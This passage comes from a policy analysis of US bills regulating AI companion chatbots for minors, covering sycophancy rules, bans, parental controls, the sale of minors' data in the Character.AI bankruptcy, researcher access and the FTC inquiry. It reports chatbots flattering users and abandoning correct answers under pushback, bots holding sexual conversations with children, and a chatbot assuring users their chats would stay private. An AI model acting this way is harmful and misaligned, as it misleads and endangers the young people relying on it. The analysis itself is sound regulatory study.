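| California SB 1119 | Companions | Determine age or protect everyone; one-hour sessions by default; annual audits | Signed September 10, 2026; applies from July 1, 2027 |

The House and Senate have yet to agree. The House passed its package overwhelmingly, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On August 5, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators considered the House package "toothless". A broader bill on online services went to the Senate floor by a unanimous vote the same day, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety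 Act* (2026). In mid-September, NPR found that there was still no federal law governing AI systems.

Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) names Adam Schiff, who had sent Prinstein questions about usage warnings, as the lead cosponsor of the SAFE KIDS Act, but that connection doesn't show that Prinstein supports the bill. In his testimony and written answers, he named only one bill that the APA endorsed, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which concerns research on social media platforms. He testified before any of the federal bills in the table were introduced. A sponsor who wants to claim his support, or the APA's, needs a statement of that support, even if the bill's wording closely follows his.

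In June, the White House was negotiating to override some state AI laws in return for its support for bills on children's safety and other priorities in Congress, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Such a deal could weaken or displace state laws like SB 1119. The GUARD Act would leave in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as it does.

### Parental controls or a different product

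ITIF argues that most of these decisions belong to parents, because a feature that harms one child may help another and parents know their child's maturity better than a legislature does. It wants companies to offer time limits, content filters and control over rewards. It concedes that some designs exploit children, such as a companion that turns "sad" when a user fails to log in every day. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits rewards at unpredictable intervals, but ITIF would rather let parents switch such features off.

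Prinstein had rejected this approach the year before in his answers to Senator Booker. He described constant agreement as the core of the product and "not a feature that a parent can simply turn off". IAPP quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal making the same point at the hearing by comparing the companies to a carmaker that sells a car without proper brakes and blames the driver for the crash.

ITIF's own proposal weakens its case here. ITIF suggests that platforms could add a control for sycophantic language to their parental settings. A company that can build that control can also turn it on for every minor by default and let parents turn it off. This would protect children whose parents never open the settings, which is the purpose of safe-by-default rules.

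Parental controls can also go too far. Prinstein's dashboard would give parents only a general summary, but ITIF says the CHATBOT Act would collect logs of children's conversations. ITIF points out that teenagers ask chatbots about their sexuality or health because they feel unable to ask at home, and that some parents don't have their child's interests at heart. A summary of hours of use and late-night use is enough for most parents to start a conversation without a transcript.

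### Writing a rule on sycophancy

New York's S 9051 would ban "outputs that prioritize flattery or sycophancy". Before Newsom signed SB 1119, ITIF described it as prohibiting "excessively sycophantic" responses. ITIF objects that nobody can define the term, since what one user considers polite another considers flattery. Citing a study in *Science*, it adds that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. It also says Anthropic found only 9% of its chatbot's answers sycophantic.

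The preference for flattery strengthens the case for regulation more than it weakens it, because a company that makes its bot more candid may lose users to one that doesn't, and so has little reason to change first. The 9% rate is also less reassuring for heavy users, since a teenager who gets 50 answers a day would receive four or five sycophantic ones.

Sycophancy is hard to define, and neither bill's phrase would give a company much guidance. A drafter could define it by a test in which a tester asks a chatbot the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached, and counts how often the answer changes to match the opinion. A second test would count how often the chatbot drops a correct answer when the user merely objects. Neither test penalizes "please" or "thank you", and a legislature or agency could set a limit on the number each produces. The tests would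 miss subtler flattery, such as calling every poem brilliant. JCOTS also found little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, so the first limit should be modest and easy to revise.

### The case for a ban

Supporters of the GUARD Act think the companies have had their chance to fix the products themselves. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" Senator Blumenthal said when the committee approved the bill, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. He called it "a matter of life or death" and predicted that companies would fight it with lawyers, lobbyists and appeals to the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Medill quotes Senator Josh Hawley, the bill's sponsor, telling the committee that "no amount of profit" justified what had happened to the families. His office's *Senator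 Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) lists "emotional companions" among the things children need protection from, alongside sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. On this view, simulated friendship is itself a danger to children, even when the chatbot is better behaved.

A ban is also simple to state and doesn't require anyone to invent a test first. Character.AI showed that a company can adopt one when, after lawsuits over deaths, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots (The American Prospect, 2026).

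ITIF replies that a ban would take away support at hours when no friend or adult is available, while more than 122 million Americans live with a shortage of mental health professionals. Adults would have to identify themselves or lose access to lawful speech, which invites a First Amendment challenge, and children often find ways around bans. In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 243 and AB 1064 amid what *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) called a "lobbying blitz". Governor Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, which ITIF describes as a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

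Losing support is a serious objection to banning minors from ChatGPT, which many teenagers use for schoolwork and health questions. It is a weaker objection to banning simulated romance with a 14-year-old, which the Kim–Husted bill would also prohibit, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The GUARD Act's weakness is that its definition may cover both ChatGPT and simulated romance.

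Blumenthal's comparison with a car suggests that a law could keep minors off products built around a persona or a simulated relationship until each one passed an independent test, just as a regulator keeps a car with bad brakes off the road until the maker repairs it. Minors could still use general-purpose chatbots with protective defaults. None of the bills in the table clearly adopts this compromise. The testing requirement would give companies a commercial reason to help develop the tests that Prinstein's proposal lacks.

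## Minors' data, researchers' access and the FTC inquiry

Prinstein's remaining requests were that Congress stop companies from selling what young people tell chatbots and let independent scientists study it. Because both requests apply to the same records, a strict privacy rule can shut out researchers, and a broad access rule can expose the children the research is meant to help.

### The privacy requests

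Prinstein told senators that the data AI systems collect from minors can include a child's secrets, medical history, questions about sexuality and accounts of mistreatment. He feared that companies' use of this data could later harm the child's chances in education, employment or insurance. His main remedy was a ban on the sale of minors' health or personal data collected by AI systems, or its "unapproved use for commercial purposes".

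Prinstein repeated the APA advisory's recommendation that adolescents' data stay private by default and that any sharing require a "conscious and informed opt-in", but he did not specify whose approval would count. He had just said that most adolescents cannot give meaningful, informed consent to what AI companies do with their data. If that is right, a 14-year-old's tap on "I agree" protects her very little. Asking a parent instead creates another problem, because a parent who has to approve the use of a child's chats may reasonably want to read them first.

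Drafters can avoid much of this difficulty by banning the sale of minors' data and its use in targeted advertising, even with consent, and keeping opt-in for uses such as research. Drafters should also specify whether training the next model on minors' chats is a commercial use. It surely is, but a company could call it product improvement.

Prinstein's proposed right to "mental privacy" covers only data from wearables and other sensors. It would protect the pulse readings from a teenager's watch, but not the messages in which she says she can't sleep and hates herself. The ban on selling data would cover the messages, but it might not cover the company's own conclusions about her, such as a suicide risk score, because the company produces them rather than collecting them from her. A better definition of mental privacy would include any data that a company uses to infer a mental state, along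 with the inference itself.

### What existing law covers

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 generally requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. It protects only children under 13, and it applies only to services that are directed at children or whose operators know that a particular user is under 13. The law already covers the talking toys in Prinstein's testimony, which film a toddler's home through camera "eyes". It is much less useful against a general-purpose chatbot whose terms exclude young children and whose operator can say it didn't know they were using it.

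The act does not protect users aged 13 to 17, who rely on state law and on the FTC's general power to act against deceptive practices. Federal health privacy rules rarely help, because they bind health care providers, insurers and their contractors, and a companion app is usually none of these. California goes further than federal law by requiring opt-in consent before a business sells data that it knows comes from someone under 16. But teenagers aged 13 to 15 give that consent themselves, and Prinstein doubted that most adolescents could do so meaningfully.

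Prinstein wanted a strong federal privacy law to fill these gaps, but did not say whether it should override state laws. In June 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta led a coalition against federal legislation that he said would weaken state privacy protections, according to his office's *Consumer Protection* page. A federal bill that sets minimum protections and lets states go further would avoid that objection.

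### The Character.AI sale

Character.AI's bankruptcy tested these rules. The company filed for protection from its creditors on October 12, 2026, and proposed to sell nearly all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). These included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, but it still held their earlier chats.

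When a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data, a US bankruptcy court can approve a sale that breaks the policy only if nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. The court must also appoint a privacy ombudsman, who independently advises on how the sale would affect consumers. The policy's exact wording therefore matters. Character.AI's policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office nevertheless called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it might permit the sale of some users' chats.

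The chatbot gave a less ambiguous answer when users asked whether it would share their conversations: "not without your explicit permission". A teenager is far more likely to ask the chatbot than to read the policy, so a law against false claims by chatbots should cover their claims about privacy.

Nguyen (2026) reported in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the court agreed to an ombudsman in November. By then Character.AI had a lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered $10 million in cash. According to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the firm had been set up only a day before Character.AI chose it, and the company later disclosed that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order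 transferring the chats without further user consent.

On November 23, forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and it could resell the chats. Some of the chats were sexual conversations between bots and children, and in others users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm. The attorneys general wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

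Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data. Other users' information would move with the platform so they could keep their accounts. As of December 5, 2026, the sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

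The exclusion gives the states part of what they wanted, and the higher price suggests that leaving out minors' data need not make a company unsellable. But several kinds of data from minors could still reach the buyer:

- **Chats from minors who gave a false age.** The 2.1 million figure counts accounts whose users declared an age under 18, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. If the company relies on the same declarations, a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 will have her chats transferred.
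- **Chats from users who have since turned 18.** The states' filing, which Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, quotes, refers to chats created when users were minors. The company's promise refers to accounts of under-18 users, which may leave out someone who wrote at 16 and is now 18.
- **Models trained on minors' chats.** The buyer also gets the company's AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that these may derive from data the company had no right to use.

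A law could close the first two gaps by protecting any data a person created before turning 18 and by requiring sellers to look for signs that a stated age is false.

The company also insisted that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", since the buyer would continue to run the platform. California's privacy act also generally doesn't count a transfer in bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes over the business and uses the data as the act allows. The only thing Prinstein's wording clearly bans is the "sale" of minors' data, so it might not cover a transfer like this. A drafter should write "sell or transfer" and name bankruptcy and mergers.

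### Access for independent scientists

Prinstein wanted Congress to fund long-term research, but he gave no sum and named no agency. He was more specific about access in his answers to Senator Coons. He wanted researchers to have large sets of anonymized conversations, which would show what young people ask, how bots respond to distress and how use changes over time. He also wanted them to have access to the algorithms behind the bots' responses and engagement features, and to the training data or at least detailed information about it. With the user's full consent, they would also be able to link chatbot use to surveys or health records.

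Some of the research he proposed doesn't need this access. Scientists can check a chatbot for racial bias by describing patients who differ only in race, and check its diagnoses by giving it standard descriptions of symptoms. Clark's study of fictional teenagers worked in much the same way. The main obstacle to such tests is the legal risk Torney described, which comes from terms of service.

But only the companies know how much real teenagers use their products and what they talk about. According to the Justice Department filing that Smalley reports, Character.AI's customers spend an average of two hours a day on the platform. The young users in the monitoring data from Maheux and colleagues averaged under three minutes a day on all AI apps. The two-hour average includes adults, so outsiders can't tell how long teenagers spend on Character.AI.

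The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which the APA has long endorsed, would give scientists a legal way to get data from social media platforms. Under the version that Coons and other senators introduced in 2023, researchers would submit proposals to the U.S. National Science Foundation, and platforms would have to provide data for approved projects under privacy safeguards. In September 2025, Coons told Prinstein that he was developing a similar bill for AI companies.

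An AI version of the bill would need to redefine "platform" and account for the privacy of chats. Social media researchers can learn a great deal from public posts, but a chat has only one human participant, who usually expects nobody else to read it. The bill would also need a suitable size threshold, because one meant for the largest social networks could exempt Character.AI, which had 12 million monthly users worldwide in October 2026.

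### Studying chats without exposing children

Prinstein's request for anonymized data is hard to meet because a chat can identify someone without naming her. In a hypothetical town with 300 15-year-old girls, where one in 50 plays the cello and one in 20 has parents who separated this year, fewer than one girl on average would fit both descriptions. A chat that mentions both would probably identify its author to anyone who knows her. A lonely teenager who talks to a bot every night will reveal far more than two facts about herself.

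To study how a user changes over time, researchers need all of the user's chats linked under one code, and to add health records, someone has to know whose code it is. Such data are pseudonymous, because someone can still trace them to a person. A law that allowed access only to anonymized data would therefore rule out much of the long-term research that Prinstein ranked highest.

Companies have to analyze chats to detect distress or dependence. Character.AI gave risk scores to users it flagged and, according to the Illinois Attorney General, put those scores up for sale with the chats. A law that requires detection should therefore bar companies from using the results for anything else, set a date for deleting them and keep them out of any later sale.

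Researchers can avoid using children's data by setting up test accounts that pose as teenagers. These accounts show how a bot behaves, but not how children use it or what happens to them afterwards.

A secure research facility is probably the best way to give researchers access to real conversations. The Census Bureau already lets approved researchers analyze confidential records inside a controlled system, and its staff check the results before releasing them. A university or public agency should run a similar system for chats, because a chatbot company that hosted the data could see what researchers were looking for. The company would still supply the records, so someone would have to check that it had left nothing out.

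A company could instead run the researchers' software on its own chats and release only totals. No outsider would read a conversation, but small error rates would badly distort counts of rare problems. In the earlier example of crisis alerts, the more sensitive detector would count 10,890 children in danger when the true number was 1,000. Researchers could correct the total by reading a random sample of chats, so they would still read some conversations, but fewer.

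Studies that link chats to health records need volunteers. A teenager could download her conversations and give them to researchers with a parent's permission and her own agreement. This consent would be real, but teenagers with something to hide from their parents would be the least likely to join. Research ethics boards can sometimes waive parental permission, as in studies of abused children, and an access law should preserve that option.

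Deleting minors' old chats protects them from a future buyer, but it also destroys evidence. Character.AI did not say in its announcement what it would do with the minors' data it is keeping out of the sale. Those records could help families who sue and scientists who study how minors used a companion chatbot before the company stopped their open-ended chats. A court could address both concerns by ordering that a sealed copy be kept for lawsuits and approved research and that everything else be deleted.

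### The FTC inquiry

The FTC can require companies to answer questions that they could refuse to answer for a scientist. On September 10, 2025, six days before the hearing, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' possible harm to children and teenagers (FTC, 2025).

The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders are not accusations of lawbreaking. The companies still have to respond, and according to PPC Land they had 45 days from receiving the orders to submit detailed reports.

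The FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement, approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. It also asked what they tell users and parents, how they enforce age limits, and how they use or share personal information from conversations.

The answers could help with several of Prinstein's requests. They could show whether any company already does testing like he wanted, which would give a drafter a starting point, and whether companies commonly share minors' data or Character.AI is an exception. The question about approving characters comes closest to the APA's earlier complaint to the FTC about bots that pose as therapists.

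But the inquiry can't replace independent research, because the companies report on themselves and the FTC generally has to keep their trade secrets confidential. A company that never measured whether its bot makes teenagers lonelier has no result to report. The FTC also left out PolyBuzz, the most popular companion app in the data from Maheux and colleagues.

Such studies can also be slow. The FTC sent 6(b) orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. AI companies replace their models much faster. The FTC would help researchers most by publishing, as early as it can, a list of the data each company keeps about minors, so they know what to request.

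### How many young people use chatbots for support

Without company data, researchers mostly have to ask young people about their chatbot use, and the results differ widely. In a survey of over 24,000 students in England, 2.7% reported using chatbots for mental health support. In a paper in *JAMA Pediatrics*, the figure was about one in five US teenagers and young adults. A legislator who saw only the English figure might fund a small program, though the US figure suggests that such use is common.

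The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for the English figure would be about 0.2 percentage points in a simple random sample of 24,000.

Age probably explains some of the difference between the US and English rates, since the US figure includes young adults, but probably not all of it. If half the US sample were teenagers who used chatbots for support at the English rate, the young adults' rate would have to be about 37%, nearly 14 times as high, to produce an average of one in five.

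The wording of a question can matter as much. A student who asks a bot how to get over a breakup may not call that mental health support, and fewer people will report using a bot for support in the past month than ever having tried it. The two countries may also differ in how easily a young person can see a counselor.

Prinstein has since surveyed over 2,000 middle schoolers, an age group that includes children on both sides of 13, the age when federal privacy protection ends. He also helped convene a research conference in October 2026. As an inexpensive next step, researchers could agree on standard questions and age bands, and companies could publish how many users they have in each band and how long those users spend with the bot. This would not require anyone to read a chat.
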